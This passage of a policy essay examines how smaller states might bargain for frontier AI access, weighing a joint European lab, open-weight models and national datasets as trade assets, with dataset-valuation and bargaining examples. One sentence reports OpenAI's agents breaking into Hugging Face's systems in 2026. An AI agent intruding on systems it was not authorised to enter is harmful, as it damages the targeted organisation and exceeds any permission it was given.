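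The blueprint's computing power would come from machines that Europe already has or plans. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU has committed more than €20 billion to further capacity, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues think this could support frontier training within a few years, but they expect that the members would need much more investment to keep up afterwards.

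That timetable has already slipped. The EU didn't open its call for gigafactories, now seven of them, until 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Builders would have to work extraordinarily fast to finish them by the end of 2027.

Leicht's estimate in *The Moonshot* is far higher, at about $500 billion over four years. Abecassis and colleagues' projections for 2028 cover only one computing cluster and one training run. A competitive laboratory also needs chips for experiments, failed attempts and the AI coding agents that now do much of its programming. Leicht allows for about 3 million advanced chips, with data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts, at a cost of $275–300 billion. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would provide less than a quarter of that number. Leicht admits the figures could be off by a lot, but they would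 have to be too high by a factor of ten or more to bring the project near the sums European governments have discussed.

The plan may face harder problems than money. Abecassis and colleagues concede that it assumes continued access to computing hardware, much of which American companies sell. Washington could withhold the chips, or offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, which leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely core. To discourage defection, members would have to commit most of their money and equipment in a form they could not take back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Leicht also questioned whether Washington would accept an open model that undercut American companies after four months and gave terrorists the same abilities.

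Supporters have two good replies. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, worries that a price of $500 billion becomes an excuse for doing nothing. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a project that failed to reach the frontier would leave its members with skilled researchers, good datasets and data centres they could use for other things. Both points justify spending something on a joint effort, but neither shows that it would give the members a frontier model. The blueprint rates a partnership above imports, open models and national champions because it assumes the partnership would produce one, while judging the other three by their known faults.

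Seven European countries took a first step on 2 December 2026, when President Macron's office announced their joint laboratory, EFAI, in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). It will be a non-profit with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of work in the second quarter of 2027. A billion euros would pay for roughly one leading training run at the price Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2026. A more ambitious group, which includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*,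 2026), three times the share Abecassis and colleagues gave for the EU in 2025. Until governments pay for something on that scale, a joint model will not help a state that has to negotiate next year.

### Whether a state needs the best model

Leicht and Ball advise governments to import frontier AI and concentrate on adapting their institutions to it, rather than wait for "a sovereign solution that never arrives". In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that governments should import the best AI available. If AI makes competition faster, a small difference in quality may decide which company wins, as microseconds already do in financial trading. Regulatory filings and legal challenges produced with strong models could also swamp officials who have only weak ones. Leicht has also co-written a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, and this advice to importers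 fits that aim.

Decent evidence suggests that a slightly older model is enough for much ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue past $65 billion. If businesses were paying that much for those abilities, a country that can now download models with them has not missed most of the benefit. It may still lose out to competitors with better models, the part of Leicht's argument that this comparison does not answer.

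Others object to the dependence itself. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra attacks Leicht's strategy. Both agree that Europe has valuable industrial data and expertise, but Leicht wants to combine them with American frontier models, which Caffarra calls "a recipe for further capture". She also rejects the premise that frontier models are at the core of all economic value. Canada has moved some way towards independence by investing in its own capacity and forming coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Brookings would limit such efforts to critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. That seems the most sensible approach, because the case for independence varies by use.

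Cyber defence is the strongest reason to want the best model. UK AISI describes the lag of open models as preparation time, when defenders with closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A state that relies on open models gets no such preparation time, because criminal groups get the same models on the same day. Open models are already dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the update was available to install, so users could not protect themselves by updating promptly.

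Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. Governments will find this hard to answer, because their hospitals and power stations run old equipment. They need time to repair it, and getting a better model early gives them some.

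For military planning, a general staff would like a model at least as good as its opponent's, but it would be reckless to depend on one that a foreign government could withdraw in a crisis. Abecassis and colleagues say that defence planning should not rely on systems to which a state may lose legal access. It follows fairly directly that the staff should choose a weaker model it controls, perhaps with a better foreign one for training and exercises. States that expect to fight alongside the leader may reasonably accept more dependence than states that may one day oppose its policy.

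How much a research team needs the newest model depends on how fast its field moves. A team testing a vaccine over several years loses little if its model is six months old, whereas two teams racing for the same patent may both need the best one. The need is greatest in research on AI itself. If frontier systems become better than human experts at improving AI, each generation will help its owner build the next, and Abecassis and colleagues expect followers to fall further behind. A state that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to seek a share in development, because using a finished model would not close the gap.

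### Two states with different needs

Suppose two states each have ten million people. Hackers working for a hostile neighbour regularly attack the first state's hospitals and power grid. The second state wants a tutor for schoolchildren in a language that hardly anyone abroad speaks.

The first state has few users, perhaps some hundreds of specialists, and needs quality. If they ran the equivalent of 1,000 of UK AISI's network tests every day at $85 each, the state would spend roughly $31 million a year, or $3 per inhabitant. Using GLM-5.2 at $46 per test would save about $14 million, but the saving isn't worth it if it means working half a year behind a well-equipped attacker. The newest models may cost more, but prices would have to rise a great deal to change this conclusion.

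This state should ask for guaranteed use of the best cyber model, starting on the same day as the leader's own hospitals and power companies. It should also ask to run the model on servers inside the country for work that reveals the layout of its networks. Early testing would help if it has people who can run the tests; otherwise it could ask for the findings of an ally's institute. It has little reason to ask for the weights, because the leader would regard sharing them as the greatest risk and they would lose most of their advantage within months. If its access is cut off, it can use an open-weight model that runs on its own machines and that its staff practise using.

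The second state has perhaps a million pupils, so the cost of each lesson matters more. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lessons are a different kind of work, but a 45-fold price difference leaves plenty of room for error. No opponent benefits if the tutor is six months old, and if the model stays the same all year, teachers only have to check it once. Schools with poor connections may even be able to run it themselves, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

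The ministry should therefore download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on local textbooks. The main uncertainty is the local language, which a model may write badly even if it does well on general benchmarks. Teachers should test several models before the government negotiates with anyone. If one passes, the state can use it as a tutor without giving up its data. If all fail even after fine-tuning, the state can ask a developer for the right to fine-tune a closed model or, better, ask it to include the language in the training of its next open model.

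## Finding data the leader cannot get elsewhere

A state that knows which form of access it wants has to find data to offer in exchange, and most government archives would not interest an AI developer. guywj's *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* criticizes policy papers for advising middle powers to "leverage data" without explaining which datasets would give them leverage. Four tests help narrow the search.

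### Four tests for a dataset

A dataset helps in a negotiation only if it meets four conditions. It must improve something the leader cares about (usefulness). The leader must be unable to collect, buy or simulate it at reasonable cost (scarcity). One institution must be able to grant or refuse its use (control). Supplying it must be lawful, and the public at home must tolerate it (permission).

How useful the data is depends on whom the state is trying to persuade, because the leader's government and its companies want different things. Combat footage probably interests the Pentagon more than it interests a company that earns its money from coding tools. In 2026, a foreign government needed both the developer and Washington to agree to access, so it may have to offer something to each.

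A developer can measure data's usefulness with an ablation, which compares the scores of a model trained with the data and one trained without it. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the business site 虎嗅网, reports that Chinese developers now test suppliers' data this way and blacklist those whose data is messy. An example in Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) shows why they check. An order worth 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) passed through so many subcontractors that the last one earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Specialists had labelled the first 5 per cent carefully, and the other 95 per cent was padding. A ministry should expect a developer to check more than a carefully prepared sample, and it can run its own small ablation on an open-weight model before negotiating.

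To judge how scarce its data is, a state has to compare it with the best substitute available to the leader. guywj argues that the United States cannot replicate the records of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) because it has no centralised health service. This argument holds for records that follow a whole population through every clinic and hospital for decades, but it is weaker for medical images. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, mentions a project by the data company Scale AI and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to annotate 1.5 million heart ultrasound scans, so another million from abroad might add very little.

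A country cannot control its data if too many people own it or if a developer can bypass the owner. A developer can hire the country's doctors individually online to provide expert answers, without asking the health ministry. A ministry that uses a foreign model without forbidding training on its staff's questions may give away material it hoped to sell.

Permission to share data depends on privacy law, copyright and politics. *Common Corpus* (2025) cites GEITje, a Dutch language model whose developer took it down to avoid legal disputes after complaints about the Dutch texts used to train it. A government can change the law, but voters may still object to a foreign company profiting from their medical histories.

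### Six candidates

| Data | Usefulness to the leader | Scarcity | Control | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat footage | High for armed forces and defence companies, lower for general models | High, since few armies are fighting a modern war | High if the defence ministry holds the footage | Manageable if it hides positions and identities |
| National health records | High for medical research and products | High for whole-population histories, lower for scans | High in a single national system, low where each hospital keeps its own | Difficult because of privacy law and public distrust |
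| Factory sensor data | High for robots and industrial software | Moderate, since both leaders could collect their own | Low, with thousands of separate firms | Firms fear exposing trade secrets |
| Small-language text | Modest, since few customers speak the language | High if little of it is online | Divided among publishers, broadcasters and libraries | Depends on the copyright holders |
| Satellite archives | Moderate, for mapping, farming and intelligence | Low for most images | High for a state's own satellites | Easy except for sensitive sites |
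| Unpublished experimental results | Potentially high for science | High, since they never left the laboratory | Low, with thousands of laboratories | Scientists expect research to be open |

Combat footage is the best data to trade, and guywj agrees. It becomes outdated quickly as weapons and jamming change, so the buyer has a reason to come back for more. Health records could be nearly as good in a country with a single national health system that the public trusts, but few countries have both the system and the trust.

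A state can own a satellite archive outright and still have little to trade, because the United States and the EU give away images from their Landsat and Sentinel satellites and private companies sell sharper ones. The state could improve its position by adding information that can't be seen from orbit, such as how much each field yielded at harvest. guywj argues more generally that labelled data is worth more than raw data because the labels contain their writers' expertise.

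No single body controls most factory data or unpublished results. A government could try paying firms or laboratories to deposit their data with one body that sets the terms. For factory data, this might work in a single industry with a few large firms. But it would be a slow way to prepare for a negotiation, and the firms might prefer to sell their data directly.

Small-language text has a different weakness, which is that the state usually wants its language in the model more than the developer does. If the developer trains on the text, the state gets what it wanted and has little left to bargain with for anything else.

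### How short of data the leaders are

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of human-written text, after discounting poor text and allowing for the reuse of good text. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of 2024 continued, developers would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. The estimate is two and a half years old, but *Science and Technology Daily* was still relying on it in October 2026.

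Developers' consumption of training data has grown fast. *Common Corpus* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion tokens, while the Chinese company Alibaba used 36 trillion for the smallest version of Qwen 3. That is 120 times as much, and about 3,000 times the most efficient amount for a model that small. Developers overtrain small models because training on more data improves them, and they are cheaper to run than large ones. If all 36 trillion tokens had been public human text, they would have made up about an eighth of the estimated stock, and a developer that wanted ten times as many for its next model would need more than exists.

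*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages that probably contains over 100 trillion tokens. The archive adds three to five billion pages a month, or 12 to 20 per cent a year. This is far slower than the growth in the amount of text developers use, and AI systems produce a rising share of new web text.

Owners are also closing off text that already exists. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, has risen sharply since mid-2023. *The Data Crunch* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, adds that lawsuits have produced some of the largest copyright settlements ever. A developer may therefore want a dataset with a clear legal title even when it could find similar material online.

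This doesn't prove that a developer will want the data a particular trailing state has. Developers short of general text need variety and volume, and ten million land-registry entries provide neither. The data developers buy is better evidence of what they lack.

Their spending has moved towards the later stages of training, with demand shifting from labelled pictures and text to tasks, training environments and verifiers, according to 虎嗅网. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting system, in which a model attempts a task. A verifier is the program or set of marking rules used to judge whether the model succeeded. Chinese developers also pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($140–420) for one record of how a real user worked through a problem, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complicated job.

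Some of this material comes from start-ups that have closed or been sold. Mercor, an American firm that supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, has been looking for such companies to buy their internal records, including code, emails, chat messages and recorded video meetings. 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports offers as high as several hundred thousand dollars. Developers want these records because they show how people get work done, including the false starts that never reach a published document.

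Governments have long kept records of how officials handled each case in tax offices, courts and customs posts. Few national data strategies treat these records as an asset. Governments might not be permitted to share them, since they contain citizens' private information, and a developer could hire retired officials to write similar tasks instead. But the records are closer to what developers now pay for than most archives of finished documents are.

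### How Washington and Beijing seek more data

American think tanks have begun to propose obtaining foreign data through diplomacy. FAI's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* (2025) proposed that the United States Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements, ask friendly governments to license important data for AI training. Where possible, the agreements would be exclusive, so that China could not use the same data. *The Data Crunch* repeats the idea and adds a domestic programme, a US Data Accelerator, to make the federal government's records usable for training.

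Washington has not adopted these proposals as general policy, but they show what an American negotiator may ask of a trailing state. FAI also wants new trade agreements to call expressly for data sharing and "unencumbered cross-border data flows" for training. A state that accepts such a clause in return for lower tariffs on its fruit may lose the right to refuse to share data, and with it any chance of charging for particular datasets later. Trade ministries often negotiate these clauses without the health or defence officials who hold the data.

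An exclusive licence removes the other leader as a possible buyer, and the owner should price that loss separately. It should also ask whether exclusivity would achieve much, because American data companies already supply Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The figure is second-hand, from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Still, the business appears to be growing. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants to open an Asian office next year and win more clients there, including Chinese ones.

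In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that Washington can stop these sales under existing law. If it did, Chinese developers would have to find that data elsewhere. A trailing state with similar data might then get a better offer from Beijing, but the United States might also press it to refuse.

China is trying to produce more data at home. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) describes a draft plan that China's National Data Administration published in June 2026 to create validated datasets for particular industries by 2028. The plan covers manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, finance, health care, education and scientific research, and newer fields such as robotics and self-driving vehicles. If it succeeds, foreign factory data will be worth less to Chinese developers, who will have plenty from one of the world's largest manufacturing sectors.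 But it could raise American demand, because an American robotics company facing a Chinese rival with data from thousands of factories may want to buy data from Germany, Japan or South Korea.

### The case that leaders will not need foreign data

There is a strong argument that developers who lack specialised data will stop needing it, contrary to what has been assumed so far. A developer wants data on protein structures or machine repair because its model is bad at those subjects. If the model can learn them by reasoning from textbooks and practising against a verifier, the developer no longer needs the data. A state may spend three years cleaning records and passing a law, and then find that the next model does well without those records.

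One of the three main ways developers can do without scarce data is to generate synthetic data, which a program or another model produces in place of observations. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) cites an example from robotics, a field thought to be short of recordings. A team turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots.

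They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that a verifier marks as successful. This requires a task and a way to check the answer, but nobody has to supply the answer itself. Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train a large version of Qwen 3.5. On 480 separate tasks, the share it solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent, according to EconoTimes. Mercor sells such tasks, so it had a strong incentive to choose a favourable example. Even so, training on fewer than 2,000 tasks raised the score by more than two thirds, and a company can commission that many without a government's help.

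The third way is to rely on a general model's reasoning, and the most striking evidence for this comes from protein design. In 2025 OpenAI was still training a specialized biology model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences enriched with information about their evolution and function (*Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*). In November 2026 it reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins with reasoning and ordinary code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*).

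In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. It proposed how the two surfaces could fit together and wrote code to explore suitable shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences for those shapes and selected which candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, made 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets.

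In a second round, the GPT-6 models wrote the sequences themselves, starting from proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 70 per cent of the 182 new versions bound. Among fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 66 per cent of the 272 redesigned versions still bound.

凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the first result with the 19 per cent hit rate reported in 2023 for RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. OpenAI replies that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly a team filters its candidates and what it counts as binding. On a computer benchmark for building a protein around a required fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8 per cent, with GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*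 (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 93 per cent at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, compared with 50 per cent for the specialised program DiffDock-L.

These numbers should alarm companies that sell specialised protein software and governments that planned to trade large collections of protein data, because in little more than a year general models went from needing a special version to beating some specialised programs.

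### Where the replacement has worked

The protein result is weaker evidence against the value of specialised data than against the value of specialised software. GPT-6.2 was trained on an enormous amount of published biology, which rests on decades of laboratory measurements. OpenAI concedes that some benchmark answers may have been in the model's training data. Memorisation cannot explain all of the result, since the redesigned sequences for one target, VEGF-A, differed from the original binder by a median of 50 per cent. But nobody has trained a model without the protein measurements and shown that it designs proteins equally well.

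The experiment also began with real measurements, because the model needed the structures of its targets. GPT-6 is still worse than specialised models at predicting a whole structure from a sequence. Success also varied widely between targets. Of the 35 binders, 18 attached to IL-17A and only one to TrkA. Some researchers still put protein data directly into language models, including the Shanghai and Tsinghua University team behind *AMix-2* (2026).

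In practice, the replacement has gone furthest where a computer can check the answer. Coding is the clearest case because a computer can run a program against tests. In protein design, computers can reject many bad shapes, but a laboratory still has to test whether the protein binds. Binding is only an early step in developing a drug, and OpenAI's tests did not establish that any design would be a safe or effective one.

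Developers can also automate much of the work of labelling data. *Science and Technology Daily* describes a project in which the data company Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York looked for patients with a particular type of tumour. Experts wrote eight rules for sorting medical records and checked them against 3,200 records labelled by hand. The resulting model classified tumours with 93 per cent accuracy. The rules saved the experts a great deal of reading, but the project still needed real patients' records.

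In the robot example, the developers similarly replaced scarce recordings of robots with recordings of people, which are easy to make almost anywhere. A state with a large stock of robot data has lost some of its advantage, even though the developers still needed 1,900 hours of real video.

Nobody has shown a replacement for records of particular events. A model can devise a good treatment plan, but it cannot work out how many people in Denmark stopped taking a certain drug in 2019, or why. It can simulate a jammed drone, but only with the kinds of jamming the simulator's programmers know about. Biology has the same gap. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* notes that scientists know more than 250 million protein sequences but have experimental evidence of function for fewer than 0.1 per cent of them. Its system predicts the missing functions, but those predictions still need to be confirmed by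 experiment.

Text in a small language is harder to classify. A model can produce unlimited amounts of it, but if the model writes the language badly, it will fill the new training data with its own mistakes. Repeated training on such output can make errors accumulate, which researchers call model collapse. Automated tests can filter out code that fails, but judging idiom and humour in a language with 300,000 speakers takes a speaker. Developers could hire some, so the state's archive competes with citizens who are willing to do the work for pay.

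A state deciding what to offer should therefore prefer records of things that happened over examples of how to do something. Those records may still not be scarce, since another country may have similar ones and sell them first. If the data mainly teaches a skill, the state should sell it soon, because the next general model may learn that skill anyway while the state waits for a better price.

### The Protein Data Bank

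The Protein Data Bank, the best-known scientific dataset in AI, would fail the test of control because anyone can download it. Laboratories around the world have deposited experimentally determined protein structures in this public archive since 1971. DeepMind used the archive, without having to offer any government anything in return, to train AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and largely solved a problem biologists had worked on for half a century.

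The archive became so useful because it was open. Scientists carefully labelled their structures to a common standard and sent them in because they could use everyone else's in return and the results belonged to the public. guywj doubts that a government could persuade them to do the same for a closed national collection that it planned to trade. Foreign laboratories would have no reason to contribute, and many domestic ones would refuse.

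Suppose a country had supplied 3 per cent of the protein structures used to train AlphaFold and had withdrawn them before DeepMind began. DeepMind would still have had the rest, and AlphaFold would probably have worked almost as well. The country could have credibly threatened to withhold data only by joining with many others, and they would all have had to stop their universities and journals from releasing structures.

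The same difficulty affects most data that is generally useful for science. As more countries contribute to a dataset, it gets broader, but each country has less power to withhold it. National data avoids this problem when its value comes from one place, such as a single health system's records or footage from one war, but then fewer buyers want it. guywj's example of unpublished research shows how hard it is for data to be both broadly useful and exclusive. A country could reward its scientists for reporting failed experiments and would soon have a steady supply of results that no developer has seen, but the scientists would want to publish them.

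Publishing may be the better choice anyway. DeepMind later released AlphaFold's predictions for most known proteins for free, so countries that had published their protein structures got a research tool that few of them could have built. But they had no contract entitling them to it, so DeepMind could have kept it private.

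## Estimating what the data is worth and what to ask in return

What a government can ask for useful, scarce data depends equally on how much the data would improve the leader's model and how well the leader could manage without it. Researchers can measure the improvement, but seldom before the two sides have signed a contract. The government has to guess how well the leader could manage without the data.

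### Measuring what a dataset adds

The simplest measure of a dataset's value comes from an ablation, which compares the scores of a model trained with the dataset and one trained without it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) stress in *Data Shapley* that the difference depends on the training method, the test and the other data used.

The value can even be negative. Ghorbani and Zou used records from 22 British health centres to predict who would get certain cancers. Adding patients from the Nottingham centre tended to make the colon cancer model worse. They suspected that age was the reason. Older people in the whole group were more likely to get the disease, but healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham's records did not differ significantly in age. A health ministry might therefore get better terms by leaving out some hospitals' data.

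No developer will spend another billion dollars on a frontier training run just to price one dataset. It can train small models instead and extrapolate with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. The usual form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. Developers estimate the other letters, which are constants, from experiments. Each doubling of D shrinks the last term by the same proportion, so extra data helps less and less. If b were 0.3, for example, each doubling would remove about 19 per cent of what remained of that term. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out that such equations value data by quantity alone and treat all examples as equally good. A developer can use them to estimate the benefit of another trillion ordinary tokens, but not to find out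 whether a trillion tokens of court rulings would help more.

Extrapolation from small models is also fragile. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) obtained an accurate scaling law from models with only 4 to 34 million parameters, but they had to try 256 combinations of training settings. With four combinations, they found no law. They warn that small errors compound during extrapolation, and they expect research on data, as opposed to model design, to need different techniques. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that the ranking of pre-training datasets often changes as models get bigger.

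Small trials look more useful for fine-tuning, the stage where most trailing states have something to offer. In *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a model of about one billion parameters to choose datasets, then trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on the same selection. Their method beat a simpler one at every size, by 0.4 to 2 points on an instruction-following test.

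They also tested how well a quick estimate matches the real benefit. They fine-tuned a model on Danish together with each of the 56 possible trios from eight other languages, and compared the results with estimates made beforehand. The best estimate identified four of the ten most helpful trios, and the crudest identified none. A ministry could use such estimates to decide which archive to clean first, but they are too rough to use for setting a price.

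### Sharing the credit among several datasets

A dataset's contribution also depends on what the developer combines it with. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way to divide the credit. One imagines adding the datasets in every possible order, notes how much each dataset improves the model when its turn comes, and takes the average. For dataset i among n datasets, the formula is

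φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|)

where V is the model's score, S stands in turn for every group of datasets that excludes i (including the empty group), and |S| is the number of datasets in that group.

Suppose countries A and B each have heart scans and country C has prescription records. Either set of scans alone raises a model's score by 12 points. The two sets are so similar that together they raise it by only 14. The prescriptions add 8 points whatever else the developer has, so all three datasets together add 22.

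| Order of adding the data | Gain from A's scans | Gain from B's scans | Gain from C's prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The formula gives the same result for country A, (12/1 + 2/2 + 12/2 + 2/1)/3 = 7. Country C has the weakest dataset on its own, but it deserves the most credit because nobody else can supply what it has.

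The Shapley value is a good rule for dividing a payment among hospitals that sell their records together, but it doesn't reliably predict what a buyer will pay one of them. If the developer already has B's scans, it loses only 2 points by refusing A's, so it has no reason to pay for 7. A negotiator needs this smaller number, the "leave-one-out" value, and has to know what the developer has already bought to estimate it.

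Calculating exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical as the number of datasets grows, because the developer has to train a model on every combination. Three datasets have eight combinations (counting the empty one), but the 22 health centres have about 4.2 million. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimated the values by adding data in randomly sampled orders, stopping each time more data made little difference to the model's performance.

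### Why the buyer cannot simply look first

All these methods require the data itself, which the seller does not want to hand over before it has a deal. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", by which time the purchaser has it for nothing. A buyer that can't inspect the data may instead offer the average value of that kind of data, so a country that spent years correcting its health records would get the same offer as one that didn't. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that owners of unusually good data then tend to find the price too low and leave the market.

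The paradox is more serious for some kinds of data than for others. Someone who has read a secret formula can use it, but reading a hundred health records out of ten million reveals little beyond their format, since the value lies in the quantity. A set of 2,000 tasks written by experts is closer to the formula, because a competent team could read them all in a few weeks and write similar ones.

For large datasets, then, sampling is a reasonable start. Zeng and colleagues calculate that the error in their estimates falls with the square root of the sample's size, so halving the error takes four times as many records. The buyer should choose the records at random, or it may see only the good part, as in the Chinese order where specialists had labelled just the first 5 per cent. The buyer can also check again after delivery. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), sellers state a price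 and a quality, and the buyer checks the delivered data against the stated quality, which discourages exaggeration. A government confident in its records could agree to receive part of its payment only after that check.

A trial training run on the owner's computers gives better evidence. The developer trains a model on part of the data and takes away only the test scores. The trained model has to stay behind because it contains much of the data's value. Developers may be unwilling to put a closed model on a foreign ministry's computers, where somebody could copy the weights. They can use an open-weight model instead, but the trial may then overstate what the data would add to a stronger model that already knows more.

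Cryptographers have proposed ways to appraise data while hiding both the data and the model. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) proposes using secure multi-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Such appraisals are slow for large models. *PrivaDE* (Wong and Ciampi, 2025) appraises a dataset within 15 minutes, but for models with millions of parameters, far smaller than frontier models. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles a large model of the type used for language, but needs about two hours for a single batch of data. It also relies on a third party that prepares random numbers in advance and must not collude with either side, and two states that distrust each other might struggle to agree on one.

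Sealed hardware is faster. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent for each side negotiating inside a protected chip. If the agents agree, the chip releases the information to the buyer and the money to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything. Wang and colleagues object that users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and that researchers keep finding new attacks on such chips. Stephenson and colleagues accept that the hardware can protect secrets only up to a certain value. In their simplest model, with one hardware provider, theft is unprofitable if the secret is worth less than pC/(1−p), where p is the chance of detecting the theft and C is the penalty. With an even chance of detection and a $100 million penalty, the limit is $100 million. A trailing state would have to ask who could impose such a penalty on an American chip company that had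 helped the US government.

For most states, a trial with an open-weight model on their own machines is probably the best choice. It requires no new cryptography, and a state that has run its own ablation knows roughly what the developer will find.

### How two sides might split the gain

Even a perfect measurement gives only the most a buyer should pay. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out where two equally skilled bargainers would settle, and listed "state trading between two nations" among the uses. Each side compares an agreement with its outside option, which is what it would get without a deal. Nash showed that, under a few conditions, the two sides will choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. If they can also pay each other money, each gets its outside option plus half of the joint gain.

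The figures in this example are invented and share one unit, perhaps tens of millions of dollars. Without a deal, the leader gets 70 from substitute data and the trailing state gets 40 from an open-weight model, for a total of 110. With a deal, the leader's improved model is worth 100 to it and access is worth 60 to the trailing state. Supplying the access costs the leader 5, and preparing the data costs the trailing state 10, so the deal produces 100 + 60 − 5 − 10 = 145. The joint gain is 35. Splitting it equally gives each side 17.5, so the leader should end up with 70 + 17.5 = 87.5 and the trailing state with 40 + 17.5 = 57.5.

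A plain swap of data for access leaves the leader with 100 − 5 = 95 and the trailing state with 60 − 10 = 50. Both are better off than before, but the leader gets most of the benefit. To split the gain equally, the leader would need to add 7.5, in money or in something worth as much, such as reserved computing capacity.

Now suppose the leader finds better substitute data, worth 90. The state's data still gives the leader a model worth 100, but the joint gain falls to 15 and the trailing state's share falls to 47.5. A plain swap would give the state 50, so it now has to add 2.5.

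| | Original case | Leader's substitute worth 90 | Open-weight model worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader without a deal | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Trailing state without a deal | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Joint gain | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| Leader's share | 87.5 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| Trailing state's share | 57.5 | 47.5 | 62.5 |
| Payment on top of the swap | Leader adds 7.5 | Trailing state adds 2.5 | Leader adds 12.5 |

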